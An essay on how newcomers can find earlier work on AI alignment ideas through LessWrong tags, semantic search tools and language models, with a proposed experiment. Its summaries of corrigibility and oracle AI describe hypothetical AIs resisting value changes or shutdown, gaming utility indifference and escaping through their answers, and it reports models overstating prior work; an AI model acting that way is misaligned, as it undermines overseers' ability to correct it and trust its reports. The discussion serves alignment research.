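In September 2025, no tag on the AI Alignment Forum's list had "shutdown" or "off switch" in its name. The list did include Corrigibility, but only by name. A newcomer thinking about an off switch has little reason to try that tag unless they know that "corrigible" means "correctable", so this step requires knowing the technical term.

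A list with short descriptions would help a newcomer trace an idea. The LessWrong reading list that came with the Arbital import describes corrigibility as the property of an AI that lets you do something about it if you tell the AI you gave it the wrong values. Another entry gives "don't let yourself be turned off" as an example of a sub-goal that helps with many different goals. A newcomer could recognise their idea in either description, but would have to come across the reading list first.

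The search goes much better once the newcomer opens the tag's page. As of 22 March 2026, LessWrong's article covered shutdown buttons and gave several reasons why the problem is hard. In one example, an AI that collects stamps has a reason to prevent its developers from making it want bottle caps instead, because it would end up with fewer stamps.

According to the article, penalising the AI for manipulating its developers wouldn't solve the problem, because the AI would still have an incentive to get the same result by some method that doesn't technically count as manipulation. The aim is an AI with no reason to deceive anyone.

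Another approach, utility indifference, makes the AI act as if the chance of someone pressing the button were fixed. The AI then has no reason to try to change that chance, but it can exploit the assumption. For example, if it treats the chance as fixed at 1% and arranges for someone to press the button whenever its lottery ticket loses, it will conclude that the ticket has a 99% chance of winning.

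The newcomer therefore learns that the idea is old and why simple versions of it fail. The article is less useful on recent work. It was last edited in March 2025 and treats corrigibility as an open problem. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* claims the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game, a simple model of an AI that a person may turn off. The solution gives the AI five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference to people ahead of the task.

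*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, is less optimistic about earlier work. Its abstract says that the existing literature doesn't specify goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and that the paper's method can make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. This view of the literature and the more optimistic one could both be right if Nayebi's solution makes an AI worse at its task. A newcomer who read only the article wouldn't learn about either paper. The page lists a related December 2025 post by Nayebi, but in 120th place.

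Soares's post was also far down the list, at 118th of 171 in March 2026. The oldest of the first 15 posts was Paul Christiano's "Corrigibility" from November 2018, so a newcomer who stopped after those 15 would date the idea four years too late.

On GreaterWrong, the article's links don't help either, because nothing appears under the heading "Further reading and references". The site may be dropping bulleted lists, since the line "Some open problems in corrigibility are:" also has nothing after it. A checker can use GreaterWrong for its long lists of posts but is better off reading the article on LessWrong.

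A post's place can change a lot between visits. In a September 2025 copy of the same page, Soares's post was 79th. Its karma was 52 then and 53 in March 2026, so the fall doesn't reflect a loss of interest. The older copy also had a question in 17th place with "this MIRI paper on the shutdown problem/Corrigibility" in its title, from which the newcomer could have learned that the paper existed. The question was gone from the list by March 2026. Users may have voted the tag off, or the author may have withdrawn the post.

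Surveys of earlier work may be the best posts for a novelty check, and they appeared even lower in the list. Koen Holtman's "Disentangling Corrigibility: 2015-2021" was 126th, and Max Harms's "4. Existing Writing on Corrigibility" (a 106-minute read by LessWrong's estimate) was 148th. It's worth loading the whole list and searching the titles for words such as "existing" and "review".

### An AI that only answers questions

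No tag on the AI page's list contains "question" or "answer", but Oracle AI and Tool AI look promising. "Oracle" is a technical term here, but it's also an ordinary word for a source of answers, so a newcomer could well guess its meaning.

As of 29 October 2025, the article on LessWrong's *Oracle AI* tag page describes the idea in almost the newcomer's own words. It describes an oracle as a superintelligent system "designed for only answering questions", credits the name to Nick Bostrom, and calls the idea "a regularly proposed solution". The newcomer can tell from the first two sentences that others thought of it first.

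Most of the article is about whether an oracle would be safe. One argument, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an AI has to select a few correct beliefs from a huge number of wrong ones, so it has a goal that more computing power would help it reach. To answer a question better, the AI might turn everything outside its box into computers, which would kill everyone.

The article also summarises distinctions that Luke Muehlhauser published. An oracle with goals can affect the world through its answers, so it's safe only if its goals fully match human values. Anyone who could build such an oracle could build a friendly AI directly and wouldn't need the oracle. A system without goals is more like a calculator, but even one that only makes predictions might influence people through its predictions.

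Despite its criticisms, the article reports that Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AIs that can act freely. Armstrong was still working on the idea in 2019, when he offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle. In *Contest*, the post announcing the prize, he called the oracle "a perennial suggestion" and warned that its answers might help it escape.

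Karnofsky's critique isn't among the first 15 of the page's 82 posts, but the article links to LessWrong's *Tool AI* page. On 9 May 2026, that page listed the critique second and Yudkowsky's reply third. The article credits Karnofsky with the term and describes his Google Maps example.

The Tool AI article is vaguer about why the idea might not be enough. It mentions that Yudkowsky listed several ways a tool would be as hard to specify and make safe as an agent, but it doesn't describe any, so the newcomer has to open Yudkowsky's reply to find them.

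The top post on the list links to Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which makes a different objection. Gwern argues that tools will be less intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than AIs that act by themselves, so people will have strong reasons to build agents. A systems administrator described the same temptation in a LessWrong discussion. He would often write a program to answer a question, then give it the power to act once it answered reliably.

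The search succeeds, but Karnofsky's critique isn't the earliest version of the newcomer's idea. The Oracle AI article also cites "Dreams of Friendliness", Yudkowsky's 2008 argument against question-answering AIs. Karnofsky distinguished his tool, which doesn't want anything, from an oracle, which he described as either a captive AI or one that wants to answer helpfully. Someone whose AI only answers questions may have had either idea, and should read both articles to decide which one matches.

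People have also applied the Tool AI tag to posts about useful software. The May 2026 list includes a post about repairing phones with rice and a question about how to get through 5,000 pages in a day when ChatGPT crashes. The history page for LessWrong's *Tool AI* shows that a review of AI "Deep Research" tools also had the tag at one point, but it wasn't on the list in May 2026. The LessWrong team had warned about this kind of drift, which here wastes only a little of a newcomer's time.

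### An AI that stops once a result is good enough

The AI page's list has no tag with "enough" in its name. The best match is Mild Optimization, which a newcomer might guess if they know that "optimization" means searching for the best result. The list omits Quantilization and Satisficer, the other two relevant tags.

On 18 June 2026, LessWrong's page on mild optimization opened with the pink car example from Arbital, which a newcomer should recognise. The article then explains why "good enough" is hard to define. If the AI may use any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, it may still choose one with a 99.999999% chance, however extreme. An AI that can modify itself may also find that replacing itself with a maximiser, which always seeks the best possible result, counts as good enough.

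The article presents Taylor's quantilizer as partial progress. A quantilizer starts from some distribution of possible actions, such as the actions that people might normally take. It keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* and picks from these at random. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was at the start:

chance with the quantilizer ≤ starting chance / *q*

If people would choose a disastrous but very high-scoring plan only once in a million times, a quantilizer with a *q* of 1% would choose it at most once in 10,000 times. A maximiser would choose it every time if it had the highest score. This limit is the method's main attraction, but it also restricts the good a quantilizer can do. According to the article, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of very good long-term outcomes if they are unlikely to begin with.

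Taylor's post was seventh on the list, so the newcomer would find it. It was also at the top of LessWrong's page on quantilization on 26 March 2026, but a newcomer would need to know Taylor's term to open that page. The page's short article describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

A newcomer who knew the word "satisficer" would get a different result. On 26 March 2025, LessWrong's *Satisficer* tag had no article and didn't list Taylor's post. "Satisficers want to become maximisers", from 2011, was at the top of its 20 posts. That post is probably a better find, since its title contains the main objection to the newcomer's idea. It is also four years older than Taylor's post and closer to the idea, because Taylor's quantilizer doesn't stop when a result is good enough.

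The Mild Optimization search would have gone worse before the Arbital import. In December 2024, LessWrong's article on the subject had just two sentences and a link to Arbital, which often failed to load. The article gave no reason why the idea might fall short.

One version of the idea is in the corrigibility article, where few people would look for it. A short passage there, headed "Percentalization", describes an AI that does something in the top 0.1% of all actions. This closely resembles a quantilizer, but the passage doesn't use that word. A note beside it says the passage belongs under a different topic.

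### An AI that wants people to switch it off

Suppose a newcomer has the less common idea of giving an AI the goal of getting people to shut it down. If the AI became powerful enough to do whatever it liked, it would turn itself off. As with the idea of an AI that accepts shutdown, the newcomer has to know or guess the word "corrigibility" to find the right page.

The article there doesn't discuss this idea. Its closest remark is that developers might prefer an AI to be passive about shutdown and not try to help. None of the first 15 posts looks like a match either.

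"Shutdown-Seeking AI", which Simon Goldstein posted in May 2023, was 137th on the March 2026 list. A newcomer who loaded every post and searched the page for "shutdown" would find it by its title, but someone who followed only the five steps would stop after 15 posts and might wrongly conclude that the idea was new.

An even earlier post, "Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire", appeared 12 days before Goldstein's but ranked 170th, one place from the bottom. Mr. Meeseeks is a cartoon character who exists to do a single task and is desperate to vanish afterwards, so the post very probably contains a similar idea. A newcomer who hasn't seen the cartoon would have no reason to open it, so they would find Goldstein's post and wrongly conclude that he had the idea first.

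A recent idea is easier to find under a smaller tag, so it makes sense to start with the tag that has the fewest posts. In January 2025, Roland Pihlakas posted about AIs that keep several things in balance, much as the body keeps its temperature steady. The post was 19th of 30 on the Mild Optimization page, where reading every title takes a few minutes, and 143rd on the Corrigibility page.

A new tag may take a while to reach the lists that newcomers browse. A history of the Concepts page shows that one editor added more than 20 tags in one session at Christmas, including Deceptive Alignment and Gradient Hacking. The editor explained on LessWrong that the past year had produced many important new tags. Some had probably been missing from the page for months.

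### Sorting by date

Much of the difficulty arises because tag pages usually list posts by relevance. The table shows how each target's position would change if the posts were sorted from oldest to newest.

| Target | Tag page | Date of the list | Usual place | Place when sorted by oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Introducing Corrigibility" | Corrigibility | 22 March 2026 | 118 | 2 |
| Karnofsky's critique | Tool AI | 9 May 2026 | 2 | 1 |
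| Taylor's post on quantilizers | Mild Optimization | 18 June 2026 | 7 | 3 |
| Taylor's post on quantilizers | Quantilization | 26 March 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| "Shutdown-Seeking AI" | Corrigibility | 22 March 2026 | 137 | 92 |

Sorting by date helps most with the corrigibility paper. Only "Cake, or death!" from 2012 is older than Soares's post, so a newcomer would see that earlier post at once. Sorting helps much less with "Shutdown-Seeking AI" because users had already written so much about corrigibility by 2023.

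A newcomer should go through the list twice, once in the usual order to learn what people think of an idea and once from the oldest post to find out where it came from. Posts that lack the tag won't appear either way.

### What real newcomers find

Nobody seems to have measured how often tags lead newcomers to earlier work. In November 2019, before the tag system existed, the LessWrong team sought volunteers for interviews about tagging, search and wikis, but it doesn't appear to have published the results. The other evidence is individual cases, few of which show how people searched.

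The March 2026 corrigibility page lists seven posts marked as questions. Six have some form of the word "corrigibility" in their titles, including one that spells it "corrigability". The seventh, "Why does advanced AI want not to be shut down?", is from March 2023 and uses plain words instead. It had 19 comments and a score of 2.

One explanation is that most people learn the term before they ask about the subject. Another is that users don't add the Corrigibility tag to questions asked in plain words. The page would then leave out questions from the newcomers who most needed it. Someone could check by searching LessWrong for questions about shutting down AI and counting how many have the tag.

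At least one user on the page, A.H., moved quickly from asking questions to writing about earlier work. In November 2023 A.H. posted "A Question about Corrigibility (2015)", apparently about the paper by Soares and colleagues. Within two months A.H. had published "A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility", and eight days after that, a post arguing that one approach doesn't solve the shutdown problem. A.H. clearly found earlier work, but may have found it without the tag.

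Some of the posts that look like evidence were written before general tagging began. A user asked "Why not tool AI?" in January 2019, more than a year before, and "Yet another safe oracle AI proposal" dates from about 2012. The 2012 title suggests that the author had already seen several such proposals, so people could find earlier versions of an idea without tags.

Other users sometimes point people to a concept page. In one LessWrong discussion, a user who was tired of hearing corrigibility called an unsolved problem argued that it was already solved in principle, because an AI that is uncertain about its goals will want to hear what people have to say. Someone disagreed and suggested reading Arbital's page on corrigibility. This is a good use of a concept page, but the person who needed it already knew the term and had strong views about it.

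People also recommend papers that a tag page may not list. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* announced the results of a contest for new work on corrigibility and goal misgeneralization. In a comment on that post, a researcher mentioned a paper he was about to present, "Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms". The paper argues that corrigibility isn't quite what a safety guarantee needs. It proposes that the AI should obey an instruction to shut down, avoid risky actions, and keep people alert enough to give the instruction when they are in danger. This is relevant to anyone working on an AI that accepts shutdown, and they could find it here because its author happened to comment.

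Tag searches can also fail. One user couldn't find a tag for AI alignment because they were looking for a name the site didn't use, and another created a second debate tag after missing the existing one. Both noticed the problem and told others, but a newcomer who misses an earlier version of their idea usually doesn't know it, so cases like these probably understate how often tags fail.

### How to measure it

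Researchers could test this with an experiment, first choosing about 50 alignment ideas that each have at least one earlier version on LessWrong. They should draw these at random from the site's posts and comments, because choosing them from tag pages would guarantee that every idea had a tag. The sample should include ideas from old posts, ideas from posts with low karma and ideas that appear only in a comment.

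Someone who doesn't know the technical terms would then describe each idea in plain words. Two experts would check that the description matches the original. They would also look for other early versions, so that a participant who found one of those would get credit. The contest submissions could provide more ideas, but they were written for a contest on "corrigibility", so their descriptions would need rewriting to remove that word.

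The participants would be people with some technical background who have never used LessWrong. Each would get several ideas, with 30 minutes per idea. For each idea, the researchers would randomly decide whether the participant could use tag pages or only the site's ordinary search results for posts. They would record whether the participant found an earlier version, how long it took, and how likely the participant thought the idea was to be new.

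The set should also include some ideas for which experts have found no earlier version. Without these, a participant could do well by calling every idea old. Including them would also show whether tag pages lead people to mistake a loosely related post for a match.

It would be useful to record where each search failed, because different failures need different solutions. The post may have had no specific tag, or the participant may not have guessed the tag's name, may have stopped before reaching the post, or may have opened it and not recognised the idea. More tagging would help with missing tags, aliases would help with unfamiliar names, and better summaries would help people recognise the idea in a post.

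With 200 searches and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. It would be somewhat larger in practice, because some participants search better than others and some ideas are easier to find. The estimate would still be precise enough to tell whether tags usually work or usually fail, but detecting a small difference between tags and ordinary search would require more participants.

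LessWrong could also test whether tag pages help new authors find earlier work. While first-time authors write, the site could show a random half of them the tag pages likely to be relevant. Reviewers who didn't know which authors had seen the pages would then judge whether each post dealt with the closest earlier version of its idea. The site's server logs may already show which new authors opened a tag page before publishing, but simply comparing how often they and other new authors cite relevant earlier work would be misleading, because careful authors are more likely both to open tag pages and to find earlier work in other ways.

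## Do search engines, citation links or language models find earlier work better?

Nobody seems to have compared tags with other ways of finding an earlier version of an alignment idea on LessWrong. The closest evidence comes from studies of academic papers, where language models recognise an earlier version well when they are shown it but depend on a search to find it. For forum posts, the most promising tools are new search engines that match texts by meaning, since they can find a post that has no tag and shares no words with the query.

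### Text search

LessWrong's search bar looks for the checker's words in posts, comments and wiki pages. It can find untagged posts and proposals made in comment threads, but it finds a preprint only if somebody has posted about it.

Search engines commonly rank texts with a formula such as BM25, which gives more weight to a query's rare words than to its common ones. Searching for "quantilizer" works very well because almost every text containing that word is about the right idea. Describing the idea instead, as in "an AI that stops when a result is good enough", works badly because all the words are common and an author who had the same idea may have used few of them. Text search is therefore most useful once the checker has learned the technical term from a tag page or an article.

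### Links between posts

A LessWrong post's page lists later posts that link to it. Someone who has found Nate Soares's 2014 post on corrigibility can use this list to find people who built on it. To find earlier work, they can follow the links in a recent post to its sources, and then the links in those. This works even when the posts use different terms, because an author has already connected them. Citation indexes such as Semantic Scholar do the same for papers and preprints.

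Links help only after another search has found a similar post to start from. Authors also can't link to work they don't know about, so a trail of links can end at a famous post and miss an obscure one from the year before. Sometimes a reader points out the earlier work in a comment, but the list of links to a post probably doesn't include links from comments.

### Bibliographies

A good bibliography collects papers that a forum search would miss. One LessWrong user had Claude, Anthropic's language model, go through the AI safety literature, and published the resulting database with the post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. The starting date seriously limits its use for checking novelty, because the database would contain none of the earlier versions traced in the previous section, which date from 2012, 2014 and 2015. The database also left out forum posts at first, although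 its author was working on adding them.

A reader complained that the categories were too coarse. "Adversarial Robustness", for example, grouped together several kinds of jailbreak (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training). LessWrong's AI tag has the same problem. For a single idea, a survey by someone who knows the subject, such as Max Harms's review of writing on corrigibility, is usually better because it explains how the works differ. But it covers only what its author had found by the time it was published.

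### How search by meaning works

Search by meaning uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The search engine also turns the query into a vector and returns the texts whose vectors are closest to it.

Real vectors can have more than a thousand numbers, and usually nobody can say what any one of them stands for. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each vector has only two numbers. The first is high if a text is about people controlling an AI, and the second is high if it is about switching things off.

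| Text | Vector |
|---|---|
| Query: "an AI that doesn't mind being switched off" | (4, 3) |
| Post A: "Corrigible agents let their programmers correct them" | (5, 0) |
| Post B: "Why I switch off my phone at night" | (0, 5) |

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the lengths of the two vectors. All three vectors here have a length of 5, so

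similarity to post A = (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.8

similarity to post B = (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.6

Post A comes first although it shares no words with the query. A text search would have favoured the post about the phone.

The method can still miss an idea that takes up one paragraph of a long post. Suppose nine of a post's ten passages are about phones, with the vector (0, 5), and the tenth states the checker's idea perfectly, with the vector (4, 3). If the search engine averages them, the whole post gets the vector (0.4, 4.8), and its similarity to the query is only 0.66, while the tenth passage alone would have scored 1.

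*Hierarchical Embeddings for Text Search*, on Gwern's website, describes how a single vector for a whole document doesn't let anyone search for a specific passage. Giving each passage its own vector would help, but then someone has to decide what counts as a passage.

### Words against vectors

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, compared search by meaning with BM25 on 160 research papers whose reviewers had said that a particular earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. They rewrote each as a proposal and hid the earlier paper among up to 19 others. Search by meaning ranked the right paper first for 37% of the proposals, and BM25 did so for 26%.

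In a second test, the researchers added a contribution from an existing paper to each of 100 proposals. BM25 ranked that paper first 74 times, and search by meaning did so seven times. But the test was harder for search by meaning, because the researchers had chosen papers that it ranked between fifth and 15th for the original proposal. The new proposals also stated the borrowed contribution explicitly, which probably gave BM25 many words to match.

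Anyone checking whether an idea is new should therefore use both methods and search for one idea at a time. If a draft contains three ideas, its vector falls somewhere between theirs and may not be close to the vector of an earlier post about just one of them.

### Search engines for LessWrong

At least three people have built tools that search LessWrong by meaning. *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* describes one that covers about 372,000 documents, including 36,220 posts, 289,721 comments and 6,329 short notes from LessWrong, and 40,289 posts from 173 Substack newsletters. The user enters a post's URL and gets the 100 most similar documents.

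Unlike tags, this tool can find comments. It averages the passages of a long post but treats each comment as a separate document, so an idea in a short comment may be easier to find than one in a long essay. However, the database ends at 19 April 2026 and leaves out anything with less than 5 karma, which excludes many of the obscure posts that a novelty check needs. The tool also takes a post's address as input, so someone with an unpublished idea has to start from a similar post.

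The tool in *Semantic search over every LessWrong post* accepts any text, including a draft. It covers every post regardless of karma and checks for new ones every few hours, but it doesn't cover comments. When its creator tried it on the announcement itself, the top result was the announcement of the earlier search engine. This demonstrates a novelty check well, but it is one query about a subject with an obvious match. The creator of the earlier tool replied that LessWrong's "quite imprecise" search made it very difficult to place a potentially new idea among existing ones, and hoped the site would add search by meaning as a core feature.

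*Show LW* introduces Alignment Scry, a search tool that covers LessWrong, arXiv preprints and several other sources, and includes new comments as well as posts and papers. A language model writes the queries, which can combine search by meaning with conditions such as minimum karma. For example, a checker could ask for the closest texts from before 2015. The tool can also repeat a query every day and send an email when the results change, so an author would learn if somebody published the same idea while they were still writing.

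A text whose vector is close to the query's may not contain the same idea, so some tools add a second step. *Aaron Bergman's Shortform* describes a search engine for the EA Forum that can have a small language model read a summary of each result. Bergman says this judges relevance better than similarity alone, but he gives no measurements.

### Tree of Tags, the alignment dataset and AISafety.info

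Tree of Tags, by Filip Sondej, lets readers browse the tags themselves. It dates from about 2022, judging by LessWrong's history of posts about tagging. According to *New tool for exploring EA Forum, LessWrong and Alignment Forum*, it divides a forum into two main topics. The reader picks one, which splits into two again, and so on.

If each choice halved the number of posts, a reader would need about ten choices to get from LessWrong's 20,017 AI posts to a group of 20. With a 90% chance of choosing the right branch each time, the reader would reach the right group about 35% of the time. Readers can avoid this by going directly to a tag. *New tool for exploring EA Forum and LessWrong* adds that the tool shows which other tags are most related to the chosen one. This could help someone get from Mild Optimization to Satisficer, for example. But the tool can't make up for missing tags.

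Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) combined forum posts and papers in the alignment research dataset, described in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*. The two largest sources that didn't duplicate others were the Alignment Forum and arXiv. The researchers also trained a program to recognise alignment articles, which could detect relevant ones they had originally left out. This suggests that a similar program could find untagged posts, although recognising one idea is much harder than recognising alignment research in general.

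Volunteers at AISafety.info, a site that answers questions about AI safety, say they later took over the dataset, which they publish under the name StampyAI. Its entries include the full text, authors and publication date, so it is useful for dating an idea. But *Alignment Research Dataset* describes its LessWrong material as "selected posts", so a checker can't assume it covers the whole site.

AISafety.info built a chatbot on the dataset. The site's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that the program searches the dataset for passages relevant to a question, gives them to a language model, and shows the model's summary with links to the sources. The page also warns that the model will sometimes make things up. The team's announcement, *AI Safety Chatbot*, describes it as a prototype for helping people understand AI safety. A checker can use the links as leads, but the chatbot may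 say an idea is new only because the search brought up the wrong passages.

Not all of these tools are certain to work in 2026:

| Tool | Comments | Preprints | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search from a post's address | Yes, with at least 5 karma | No | Database stops at 19 April |
| Search from a pasted draft | No | No | Working, with new posts every few hours |
| Alignment Scry | Yes | Yes | Probably working, since it launched around the end of 2025 |
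| Tree of Tags | No | No | Unclear |
| Alignment research dataset | Unclear | Yes | Unclear, but volunteers maintained it in October 2024 |
| AISafety.info chatbot | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

A related site, Alignment Research Feed, had new entries as late as 30 March 2026. It may use the same dataset, but its main purpose is to help people keep up with new work.

### Whether language models can find the source

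A language model with a search tool might be able to do the whole novelty check by itself, but studies so far have had mixed results.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 research documents written by language models, including ten from Sakana's AI Scientist. The experts concluded that the methods in 18 of the documents were copied or heavily borrowed from earlier work. The earlier papers' authors confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24% of the 50 documents. The authors in the other six cases couldn't be reached.

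The experts were told to assume plagiarism, which may have led them to overcount it. But they had limited time, so they may have missed other cases. In one proposal, a "resonance graph" was really the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a published paper. Reviewers in an earlier study had judged the same proposal without noticing the match, probably because nobody had told them to look for a source.

Gupta and Pruthi then tested automatic checks. They had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, and measured how often two models detected the copying under three conditions:

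| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Assuming the models recognised an original equally often whether a search found it or the researchers supplied it, the searches found it about 58% of the time for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. Finding the paper was therefore harder than recognising it. GPT-4o's score from memory is probably too high because GPT-4o wrote the copies. OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies they received.

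These models date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable. The test also included no new proposals, so a program that labelled every proposal a copy would have got a perfect score.

### False alarms

Liu and colleagues also tested for false alarms. They disguised 95 recent papers in four ways each, making 380 copies, and put each original in a small pool of related papers. They then removed the originals to see whether the checks still rejected the copies. They also used 400 machine-generated ideas, which a good check should let through. The pool didn't contain these ideas, but researchers later published them, at least in part.

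The researchers tested seven existing checks and one of their own, called ClaimNov, which compares a proposal with earlier papers one claim at a time. Four of the eight show the range:

| Check | Copies rejected | Copies rejected without the original | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist (version 1) | 380 | 91 | 52% |
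| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter by Si and colleagues rejected nearly everything, so its perfect score on the copies is little evidence that it can recognize copying. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, the same kind of filter, using an older model and an open search, removed only about 1% of proposals. The same kind of check can be far too lenient or far too strict, depending on the model and the papers it is given.

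False alarms can cause people to drop good ideas. Suppose someone checks 100 ideas, of which 50 are new. At the AI Scientist's error rates, the check would reject all 50 old ideas and 26 of the new ones, so about a third of its rejections would be wrong. That person should always ask which earlier work contains the idea and then read that work.

ClaimNov and CoI-Agent did very well at both tasks, but each copy's original was in a set of at most 20 papers. The researchers acknowledge that their study provides little evidence about searching a large archive, which is the part Gupta and Pruthi found hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the copies and also judged most of the checks.

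### Good judgements and misleading answers

In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six of the latest models whether 40 research questions had already been studied. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers that the models couldn't see. Asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered "no" for 98% of the questions. In its ordinary answers, it clearly said that a question was open only 8% of the time, and it usually said that related work had already answered most of the question. For all six models, the gap between the yes-or-no rate and the ordinary-answer rate was at least 30 percentage points.

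The models also described 43 of the papers they cited as answering a question almost completely, but 34 of these descriptions were exaggerated. When Zyskind had the models check each paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. He then built new answers from the yes-or-no judgements and the separate checks, which raised Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%.

Someone checking whether an alignment idea is new can ask a language model for a yes or no and a probability, then start a new session for each work the model cites and ask what that work leaves out.

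This doesn't help with works that the model never finds. In another test, Zyskind asked about 40 questions that published papers had already answered, but gave the models only papers on the same general topic. Astra correctly answered "yes" for 92% of the questions whose answers were in papers it recalled from training, but for only 21% of the rest. An obscure forum post is probably more like the papers that Astra didn't recall, so if a search doesn't find the post, the model will usually label the idea new.

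With a live search, the six models correctly judged whether a question had been studied or was still open 89 to 99% of the time, weighting the two groups equally. This is the best evidence that language models can replace other searches, but the studied questions came from published papers, which are much easier to find than a comment from 2013.

### Why these results may not carry over to forum posts

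In other studies, models grade how novel an idea is. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, compared models' grades with those of human experts on 1,381 research ideas and found that the models' grades tended towards the middle of the scale. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) uses the same ideas and gives the model a list of related papers for comparison. A grade is less useful than a source, since an idea can be a small improvement that nobody has proposed before. In Zyskind's tests, the models' novelty grades barely distinguished studied questions from open ones.

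These studies all used papers, reviews of papers, or proposals written like papers, and none tested forum posts. The same is true of the smaller *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), which tested a search-based checker on 32 ideas, and of NovBench, which has 1,684 pairs of papers and reviews according to *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026).

Papers have abstracts that state their contributions, and indexes such as Semantic Scholar cover them well. A LessWrong post may take ten paragraphs to get to its idea, or never state it directly. The published success rates for finding papers are therefore probably higher than the rates for finding alignment ideas on forums, though nobody has measured by how much. The experiment proposed in the previous section could include one group that searches by meaning and another that uses a language model.

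### What tags still add

Tags may have an advantage over these tools because they give a concept a shared name, record a person's judgement that a post is relevant, and provide a list that anyone can inspect. All three benefits matter less when a good language-model search is available.

The shared name is probably the easiest part of a tag to replace. A newcomer can describe an AI that doesn't mind being switched off, ask a language model what people call this, and should have no trouble getting the word "corrigibility". Finding that word was the hardest step when newcomers had to guess from a list of tags. The name still makes text search much more precise, but newcomers no longer need to find it on LessWrong. A model is less likely to help with an idea that never had a settled name, though that idea probably has no tag either.

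Human judgement also gives tags less of an advantage than it seems to. A post often has a tag because one person added it, perhaps after reading only the title. A model can read the whole post, and its careful check may well be more reliable than a single vote on a tag. In Zyskind's separate checks on altered research questions, the models rejected 120 of 138 false claims that a paper was a close match and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. Astra, one of the three models that made and checked the claims, also decided which were correct, so these counts might leave out some of its mistakes. Tags still have an advantage when the connection is hard to see from the text, as with "Cake, or death!", which somebody recognised as a post about corrigibility.

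A tag page's list is harder to replace because it is a definite set of posts, the same for everyone who opens it on a given day, and anyone can read it to the end or add what is missing. A chatbot's answer doesn't show which posts the model checked and left out, and asking again may bring up different ones. Search by meaning also gives a list, but it always returns the closest texts, even if none is relevant, without marking where the relevant ones end.

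A language model can make that list more useful. The Corrigibility tag has 216 posts, which is too many for most people to read closely but few enough for a model to check one at a time. The checker could ask the model whether each post contains the idea and where, then read the passages it identifies. A search by meaning could first add untagged posts and comments to the list.
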